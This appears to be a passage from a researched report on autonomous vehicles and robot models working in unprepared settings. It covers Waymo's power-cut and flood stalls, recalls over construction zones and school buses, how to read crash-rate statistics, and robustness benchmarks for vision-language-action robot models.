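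SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. According to the city's records, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's emergency line about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called that line 31 times in all, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Stopped cars also blocked public transport seven times, once for 41 minutes.

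These records fit poorly with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city had records of at least four. Neither has a complete count, because city staff were busy with the emergency and did not keep records for this purpose.

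Several experts at first suspected that the power cut had also broken the cars' mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

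At the March hearing, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo said it had waited because its practice was to let passengers finish their trips and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

### How the backlog grows

The companies that Senator Markey's office questioned all refused to say how often their cars request help, so a model of the backlog needs invented figures. Suppose ten requests arrive each minute and staff can answer eight. The queue grows by two a minute and reaches 120 after an hour. A new request then waits

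120 / 8 = 15 minutes

even though staff answer four-fifths of the demand. A queue like this gives little warning, because at seven requests a minute the same staff would have kept up.

A waiting car sends no new requests, which limits the growth of the queue. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each moving car sends one request every 80 minutes, so that ten requests arrive each minute when all the cars are moving. After an hour about 84 cars are waiting, fewer than the simple model predicts. The queue levels off at 160 cars, because the 640 still moving send eight requests a minute, as many as are answered. A fifth of the fleet is then standing still, probably at junctions, and a new request takes 20 minutes to get an answer.

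Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If staff answer the cars' requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that cannot move because another waiting car is in front of it. Smith suspects that the industry in general has poor systems for sorting these requests, but was speculating about the cause of the San Francisco jams. Waymo has since set up a form of triage for operational problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

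Waymo's remote staffing was probably tight. If about 70 remote agents were on duty in December, as there were two months later, and all of them were handling San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars. Agents do not watch the cars continuously, so they would notice a growing problem mainly through an increase in the cars' requests for help.

Suspending a service does not clear the streets at once either. Even if new requests stopped, the staff in the hypothetical example would still need 15 minutes to answer the 120 waiting cars. In San Francisco, the city received most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars returning to a depot may still have had to cross dark junctions, and some could move only after a person arrived.

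### Does a car that waits in a live lane count as Level 4?

At Level 4, the driving system must handle its own failures and reach a minimal risk condition without a person standing by. Smith argues that a car meets that standard if it reaches such a condition or keeps moving safely while it waits for advice. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 would arguably be the better label. Smith wants SAE International to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that stopping in a bad place would not qualify.

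The argument does not depend on who steers, so Waymo's usual defence, that its remote staff only advise, does not answer it. In its reply to the commission about the stoppages, Waymo does not discuss levels. It describes the wait as deliberate caution to keep a car from entering a junction when it should not, and says that staff usually answer promptly.

That defence is reasonable for a wait of a few seconds, since human drivers also pause at a dark signal, but it is much weaker for a wait of several minutes. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, when they cannot contact staff in time. A car that sat in a junction while its request went unanswered had not done that. Smith's conclusion therefore seems right for the longest stops. However, moving Waymo to Level 3 would also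 be odd, because Level 3 assumes a person is ready to take over, and an empty robotaxi has nobody on board.

Waymo's fixes reduce the number of requests cars send to remote assistance. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and Waymo can mark a region as having a power cut. Cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to a Waymo product director (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The change makes sense because a car that detects a dark signal could be mistaken, but during a known power cut the signal is almost certainly dark.

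The fix also suggests that the cars stopped largely because of a permission limit. They could cross dark traffic signals, and did so thousands of times, but Waymo required them to wait for confirmation in some cases, a rule it had introduced early in its deployment, when the fleet was much smaller. Part of the wait may still reflect a capability limit, since the software requested confirmation when it was uncertain. Comparing crash rates with and without confirmation would help separate the two limits.

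### Wuhan and other fleet-wide stalls

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. A police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). They stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). Passengers spent up to two hours trapped in cars on elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries.

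The cause remains uncertain. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", and one passenger said customer service had blamed the network. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the event to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. This explanation is plausible but not an official finding. The commentary also reports that several drivers ran into the stopped cars from behind. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the company resumed service in some outer districts in August but had still not published the cause or its repairs by early September.

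If the commentary is right, Waymo's staff in San Francisco apparently could reach the cars but had too many requests to answer, whereas Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan lost contact altogether, so more staff would have helped only in San Francisco. In both cities, though, the cars may have been physically able to drive to a safer place. As 凤凰网 describes it, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 requires a driving system to use its onboard software to respond sensibly when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

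China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that the authorisations had resumed.

Waymo cars have stalled in San Francisco for other reasons since the power cut. On 4 July 2026, dozens stalled in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and crews had to tow several that had run out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Telling the cars about a regional power cut would probably not have prevented either problem.

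Most of the calculations in an ODD apply to one car at a time, but a storm, power cut or lost cloud connection affects many cars together. A single cause can stop more cars in a larger fleet. SFMTA has asked California to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet and service area. It also wants companies to test those plans with local agencies, including on the road if an agency requests it.

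## Do driverless cars notice when the road no longer fits?

Before a driverless car can fall back on slowing down, asking for help or pulling over, its software has to detect that the road ahead has changed and give that change priority over the car's other goals. Some cars have missed the change, and others have detected it but put another goal first. A car can also detect the change and stop, but in a place that makes things worse.

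The most detailed records of such failures are safety recalls. A manufacturer in the United States that finds a safety defect files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can carry out a recall by sending them new software or restricting where they drive. A recall counts every vehicle with the faulty system, which is far more than the number that made a driving error. Waymo wrote the explanations of the causes itself, so they are well informed but not independent.

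### Closure signs and cones

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. The roadworks were planned, so Waymo could in principle have added the closures to the cars' maps beforehand. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

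A month later, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted the next day that a Waymo car had "blasted through cones" and swerved round huge trucks.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area entries, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These faults need different repairs. Suppose a lorry brakes hard in front of a car, and the next lane is empty apart from a row of cones. If the software has not recognised the closure, it needs better perception. If it has recognised the closure but treats crossing the cones as a minor risk compared with hitting the lorry, it needs a different ranking of dangers.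 Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

Cones are also hard to interpret, even when software detects every one. A row of cones has gaps wide enough for a car, but drivers know that by convention the whole row marks a closure. Software could label each cone correctly and still treat a gap between two of them as room to drive.

The 13 entries happened on only three dates. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a badly marked closure that misleads one car may mislead every car that reaches it. Statistically, the entries are closer to three independent observations than to 13. The clustering could also be useful, because the first car to enter a closure can provide a warning for the rest of the fleet. Unless the seven cars on 18 May entered within minutes of one another, no effective warning seems to have reached the later ones.

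### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo describes the general defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected.

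Waymo does not explain why the car carried on, but a simple calculation shows how a system could be set up to do so. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the water is too deep, *E* the harm from entering deep water, and *S* the harm from stopping when the water is in fact shallow. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

which is the same as

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *E*)

Suppose that on a quiet street a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as entering deep water. The car should then stop whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. On a fast road, the driver behind may run into a stopped car, so suppose a needless stop there does half as much harm as entering deep water. The threshold rises to one in three. A car that puts the probability at 20% would stop on the quiet street and continue on the fast road. (All these figures are invented.)

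If something like this happened in San Antonio, the weights may have been wrong, or the estimate of *p* may have been too vague to be much use. Better information about depth would help with both problems by pushing *p* towards zero or one, which would make the exact threshold less important. Depth is hard to judge from the surface of muddy water, for people as well as cameras. A car with a map of the road's height could in principle estimate the depth by comparing that height with the height of the water.

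Waymo's first remedy did not depend on any such improvement. To make up for the cars' limited capability, the company used weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

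### Why cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the bus was still signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature designed to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the bus's way, it moved the car.

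That feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car was blocking a school bus when the car should have waited. An engineer who tested the prediction software and the feature separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

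In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to five miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo knows of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. It knows of no collisions. It installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to treat the matter as a recall.

The school-bus case matters to the question of how far machines depend on engineered structure. A stopped school bus is about as clearly marked as anything on the road. It has flashing lights and a mechanical arm, and the law sets out what drivers must do. All of this was in place and the cars had begun to respond to it, so more paint or brighter lights would not have kept them stopped.

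The table compares the three recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | Known events | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Cars responded to the bus, then put keeping out of its way first | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One car | Car detected the water but only slowed down | Tighter operating limits from 20 April 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | 13 entries | Cars missed the closure, or put avoiding other hazards first | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |

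### Did the repairs work?

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow a car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it dealt with planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the new software. Public freeway rides returned at the end of July, beginning in Phoenix, Barmann reported.

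On 5 November, about 14 weeks later, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

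The June update may not have helped much with the traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A patrol car weaving across an open freeway would not necessarily trigger that detection. The improvement also depended on the same detection that had failed in Phoenix.

California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public six days later. A spokesperson told KQED that the repeated entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The new incidents happened after the May entries had already led to restrictions and repairs. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction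 zones and emergency vehicles before it can resume driverless operation on freeways. The order does not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, where the California order does not apply. It planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

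The order imposed a permission limit because of a capability limit that had already existed while the cars had permission. The state had approved Waymo for every type of road open to ride-hailing, so a freeway with a closed lane was inside the approved ODD on 5 November. Anyone who judged the cars' abilities by their permit would have overestimated them.

Waymo filed two more recalls the following week. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped while police directed traffic by hand. As with the school-bus fault, these cars stopped correctly and then left too early. The resemblance may be superficial, because a car could also leave early after misreading an officer's gesture.

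The recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes, so it wasn't based only on the three cars near Burlingame. On 28 November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final remedy and that its cars were still off the freeways.

The school-bus repair is in doubt too. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether it had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every affected car had the corrected software.

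That finding may be less serious than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the correction had been in use for almost twelve by the time of the inquiry. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the correction and 20 in the twelve months after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would have happened after the correction, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to about 1.7. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

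Even so, a corrected car should not regularly pass school buses. Some of the later incidents may have another cause, since a repair can work as designed and still remove only one of several causes of the same mistake. In the case described earlier, a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, and new rules for ranking goals would not have prevented that.

This makes it hard to tell from a recall how close a problem is to being solved. Engineers can trace known events and correct the software that caused them, but they know much less about the next closure, which may have different signs, a different gap between cones or a different hazard in the adjoining lane. The closed-lane problem returned after a software update, which suggests that Waymo had underestimated this variety, though the November entries could also have quite different causes from the May ones.

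### Stranded in San Francisco

Several Waymo cars got stuck when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. By then, the company had been tracking the storm for hours and had already scaled back its operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

At about 10.20 a.m., water coming up through manhole covers had flooded two lanes at Oak and Cole Streets. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger who spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city. The car pulled over about ten times as it met flooded streets, and the passenger could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street (The Machine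 Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

Waymo paused the service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., and it was still paused at 3 p.m.

The car on Oak Street made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. It apparently detected the water and stopped, even though other traffic could get through. In terms of the earlier calculation, a low threshold for stopping protects the car and its passengers but holds up the traffic behind it. Raising the threshold would get more cars across shallow water but also send some into deep water. A better estimate of depth could reduce both errors.

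Some human drivers also had trouble in the same storm. At about 10.35 a.m. firefighters had to rescue two people stranded in their cars by floodwater elsewhere in the city, whereas a passenger in a robotaxi that won't move at least stays dry. The comparison would be more useful with a count of how many human drivers crossed flooded streets safely, got stuck or turned round, but probably nobody kept one.

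The passenger whose car stopped ten times had a different problem. Each time the car pulled over, it may have been doing what its designers intended, since being parked at the roadside is a reasonable minimal risk condition. But a car that detects each flooded street only by driving up to it can follow every safety rule and still fail to find a way across town. It needs reports of flooded streets from other cars, much as Waymo's cars needed information about the whole area during the December 2025 power cut.

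A weather forecast cannot fill that gap, because it predicts rain over a region, not which drain will overflow. An operator that relies on forecasts has to choose between leaving some cars exposed and withdrawing them all. On 18 November Waymo at first left some cars exposed. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that as the next storm approached, the company paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no end date. The pause prevents cars from getting stranded, but it also removes robotaxis from the many streets that stay passable.

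Other operators have published too little for the same kind of analysis. Baidu, for example, has not published the cause of its robotaxis stopping in Wuhan, so nobody outside the company can say what kind of failure it was. Waymo appears so often here partly because it runs a large fleet and its regulator publishes its recall reports, so the number of known failures is a poor guide to which company's cars are better.

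### What crash rates can show

Waymo's cars also do a lot of driving without incident. The company provides more than half a million trips a week. Potter reports that it claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries, compared with human-driven vehicles. These figures cover "rider-only" miles, driven with nobody behind the wheel.

A comparison of this kind starts with two rates. If driverless cars have *a* crashes in *m* miles, and human drivers have *b* crashes in *n* miles, then

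reduction = 1 − (*a* / *m*) / (*b* / *n*)

Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. Over 200 million miles, drivers with that record would have about 40. If the driverless fleet had two, the reduction would be

1 − 2/40 = 95%

The benchmark of 0.2 and the count of two are invented, but they show how few crashes such a figure can be based on. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of two has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction could be from 82% to 99%. Even 82% is a large improvement, so random variation alone would be a weak reason to dismiss the result.

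The choice of human benchmark matters more. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors record almost every bump, so comparisons of serious crashes are usually fairer. The benchmark also has to cover the same mix of roads. If human drivers have 0.3 crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.1 on freeways, an equally safe fleet that drives half its miles on each would have 0.2. Compared with a benchmark based only on city streets, it would seem a third safer.

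Weather can also skew the comparison with human drivers. A robotaxi company can withdraw its cars before a storm, while many people still have to drive to work. If the human benchmark includes those storms and the driverless miles do not, part of the driverless cars' apparent advantage comes from avoiding bad weather. Passengers deciding whether to trust the service can count that caution as a benefit, but it isn't evidence of how well the cars would cope with a flood.

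Even a perfectly matched benchmark would say little about rare conditions. Continue the example and suppose that 0.1% of the fleet's 200 million miles are in freeway construction zones. That is 200,000 miles, in which human drivers with the benchmark rate would have 0.04 serious crashes. If the driverless cars were ten times as dangerous in those zones, they would still have only 0.4 on average. The chance of seeing none at all would be

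exp(−0.4) ≈ 67%

and the overall reduction would fall from about 95% to about 94%. A serious weakness in construction zones would be almost invisible in the headline figure.

Even no crashes in those 200,000 miles would not be very reassuring. When an event has not occurred in *n* miles, a common rule puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3/*n*. Here that is 15 crashes per million miles, or 75 times the human benchmark. The true rate could be far lower, but 200,000 miles would be too few to show it.

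A crash total also mixes old software with new. The school-bus fault appeared with one release, in a feature that had not caused this problem before, so miles driven before August 2025 could not have revealed it. A company can have hundreds of millions of miles on record but only a few million on its current software, and very few of those in the conditions that worry people most.

Many of the failures in this section would not count as crashes. Waymo knows of no collision linked to the school-bus fault, and it says the cars that entered the Route 101 closure hit nothing and injured no one. A car stranded on Oak Street does not add to the crash rate either, unless another vehicle hits it.

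The crash record is still relevant, because Waymo's cars could hardly have a low rate of serious crashes over so many miles if they regularly failed to detect solid objects in their way. According to Waymo's recall report, the cars that passed school buses could still detect and avoid people. A car may likewise miss the meaning of a closure sign and still brake for a worker standing behind it. This ability to detect and avoid people and objects probably helps explain how a fleet can repeatedly enter places where it should not be and still have a good crash record.

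Detecting people is less protection on a freeway, where a car that notices a worker late may not have room to stop. Construction crews put up signs and cones so that drivers change lanes long before they can see anyone on foot. A car that ignores those markers and relies on detecting people loses most of that warning distance.

Failures per encounter would be a more informative measure for rare conditions. An operator could report how many closed lanes its cars passed and how many they entered, or how many stopped school buses they met and how many they failed to wait for. Entering one in 100 closed lanes would call for a very different response than entering one in 100,000, and the recall reports do not show which is closer to the actual rate.

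The same figures for human drivers would also be needed, since people drive into closures and pass school buses illegally too. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the company's report to NHTSA does not include those rates.

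## How well do robots work in places that were not arranged for them?

Recall reports describe the closed lanes that robotaxis entered but not the ones they handled correctly. Researchers who test robot arms can count both successes and failures, and can change one thing at a time to find out what causes a failure. Most of their recent tests involve vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

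### From camera images to movements

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms, two-finger grippers and four cameras. It converts patches of the images, the words of the instruction and the positions of the joints into lists of numbers, which a single network processes together. The network began as a general vision-language model, so it could recognise a pillow before its robot training started.

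Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first produces a smaller task in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements for that task. If *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* the instruction, *m* the smaller task and *a* the movements, then

*p*(*a*, *m* | *o*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) × *p*(*m* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The instruction affects the movements only through the smaller task the model picks, so if the model picks the wrong task, the arms may still carry it out perfectly.

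Each batch of movements lasts one second and has 50 steps. A step contains 18 or 19 values for the arms, grippers, body and wheels, so a batch is about 900 numbers. The model produces them by flow matching. In training, this method mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*,

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

with *τ* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to estimate the difference between *a* and *ω* from the mixture. In use, it starts from pure noise and reaches a movement in ten steps. Suppose the noise for one joint is −0.5 and the right value is 1.0. The difference is 1.5, so each step adds 0.15. Simple motor controllers then follow the result, and no separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.

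The network has trouble in unfamiliar places because it learns mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. If a soup tin is in the same spot in every recording, "reach for the tin" and "reach for that spot" fit the data equally well. The network may learn either rule, and its behavior won't show which until someone moves the tin.

Moving the camera causes a different error. If the camera turns by 10 degrees, a tin one metre away appears where an object about 18 centimetres to the side used to appear. A model that has learned a fixed link between image position and arm position will miss the tin by roughly that much.

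The arm's starting position matters for a similar reason. A gripper 30 centimetres to the left of a cup must move right to reach it, and a gripper on the other side must move left. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains that the same intention can require very different numbers when a model expresses every movement in fixed room coordinates.

### Testing for memorised movements

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A model could therefore score well by replaying what it had learned.

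Researchers tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. All three scored above 90% on the standard version. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks.

When told to pick up the salad dressing, the robot grasped a tin of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in its place. When they removed the dressing altogether, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters. It could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it could not do one after the other.

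*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven things one at a time: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The success rate of one model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. A new background lowered it by only about 16 percentage points.

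Changes to object layout lowered scores less here than in LIBERO-PRO, and several models lost only 20 to 25 points. But this category includes both adding stray objects, which made little difference to most models, and moving the target object, which lowered their scores sharply.

When the room camera was moved, a version of the OpenVLA-OFT model with a camera on the robot's wrist scored 59.7%, while a version without one scored 16.8%. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of an object just before the grasp stays much the same wherever the room camera is. Adding one is a cheap way to make a robot less dependent on a fixed camera setup.

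Unprepared places usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Suppose a model succeeds every time in familiar conditions, 80% of the time with the camera moved, and 80% with noisy images. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 64% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per pair, and found that the combinations reduced success more than they would have if the effects were independent. Tests that change one thing at a time may therefore overestimate how well a robot will do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

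### What the 2026 models still get wrong

Models tested in 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for a model named ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces one that learns partly by predicting how a scene will change. The table compares their success rates with those of an older model before and after Fei and colleagues retrained it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

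| Model | Unchanged tasks | All changed tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed version (2025) | 97.6% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| The same, retrained (2025) | – | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

Retraining nearly solved the camera problem but barely helped with the starting position, while ΔWAM has the opposite pattern. No model in the table is good at both, but neither problem looks permanent. Progress is also uneven. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

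The retrained model reached 92.8% after training on the kinds of change that the benchmark tests, such as a moved camera. In Horswill's terms, the researchers had enlarged the model's habitat. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could cope with a kind of change that its training data didn't include.

In *X2Real* (2026), all four models tested still did worse when researchers randomised the conditions beyond those used in training, and one model's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. *MESA* (2026) tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 in a new simulated setting without further training, and each completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps. All three had been trained on data from real robots, so the artificial images and physics may explain part of the failure.

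More practice can fix some of these failures on real robots too. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to put a shuttlecock on a plate. It failed all ten attempts when the objects were in unfamiliar positions. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, it succeeded in seven of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

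### Homes that were not in the training data

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. It made consistent progress in every home, on tasks that lasted about two to five minutes.

To find out how much variety the training needed, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms outside those locations. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Each version learned from the same number of distinct examples, so the improvement came from more varied data rather than more data.

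The model described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) needed more than data from a hundred homes. Its training also included data from other robots, web images and spoken coaching, and only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase showed mobile robots doing housework. In a test with unfamiliar kinds of object, the full model put 94% of them in the right place. The figure was 74% when the model was trained without the web data, and 31% when it was trained without data from fixed robot arms in other homes.

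π0.5 is also one of the models that did badly in LIBERO-PRO. The likeliest explanation is the training data. LIBERO's demonstrations show the same few scenes over and over, so memorised positions work, whereas a model that has to put away dishes in 104 places gains little from memorising where one sink is. If so, the fragility comes less from the type of network than from the sameness of the places in which people recorded the demonstrations.

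The two tests also use different scores. LIBERO-PRO counts completed tasks, while the home tests give credit for each step, so a robot that puts away half the dishes gets about 50%. The difference can be large. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently, the robot completes 90% of the steps on average but the whole task only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. One model in X2Real finished under 5% of its tasks in familiar conditions, yet had a progress score of 34 out of 100.

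The homes were arranged for people rather than for a robot, with level floors, worktops within reach, and drawers with handles. Some of π0.5's failures occurred where the homes were less standard, such as when the robot met an unfamiliar handle or a cabinet that was hard for it to open. Stairs would also have stopped a robot on wheels. Other failures had little to do with the building. The robot's arm could hide the spill it was wiping, and the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

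Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) extends the company's tests from new rooms to new tasks. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company searched its own data and found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset.

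The coaching resembles remote assistance for a robotaxi, because the person chooses the next step and the machine works out how to move. Physical Intelligence later used the coaching instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, and the robot could then do the job without a coach.

π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had never recorded those arms folding laundry. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were controlling the arms on this task for the first time. On familiar tasks, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, or with an unfamiliar combination of robot and task, the rate is about 60% to 80%. That is a long way from the collapse in LIBERO-PRO, though a robot that fails one time in four at putting away glasses would soon be out of a job.

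### A language model with no robot training

More surprising evidence appeared in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control simulated robot arms directly. They gave it camera images, the arms' positions and a description of each task, but did not train it to control robots. It chose where the grippers should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles.

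Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. The best of 40 purpose-built robot models succeeded in 19.3%. The comparison slightly favors Astra, which received task descriptions that those models did not. But Astra could not have beaten them by replaying robot demonstrations of these tasks, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored under 1% with the same controls.

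The average combines very different results. Astra arranged blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, against 4.7% for the best robot model. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best robot model did 59% of the time. It scored 4% on precision tasks overall. In one attempt to build a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found the same division. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, while π0.5, using weights trained on other robot data, succeeded in 18. On ten harder RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate rose to 48% when Astra reviewed the movements π0.5 proposed and corrected them where necessary. Astra supplied only about one step in seven in that arrangement.

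These results show that general-purpose models have become good at identifying objects in an unfamiliar room and deciding what to do with them, but remain weak at controlling contact once the robot's gripper reaches an object.

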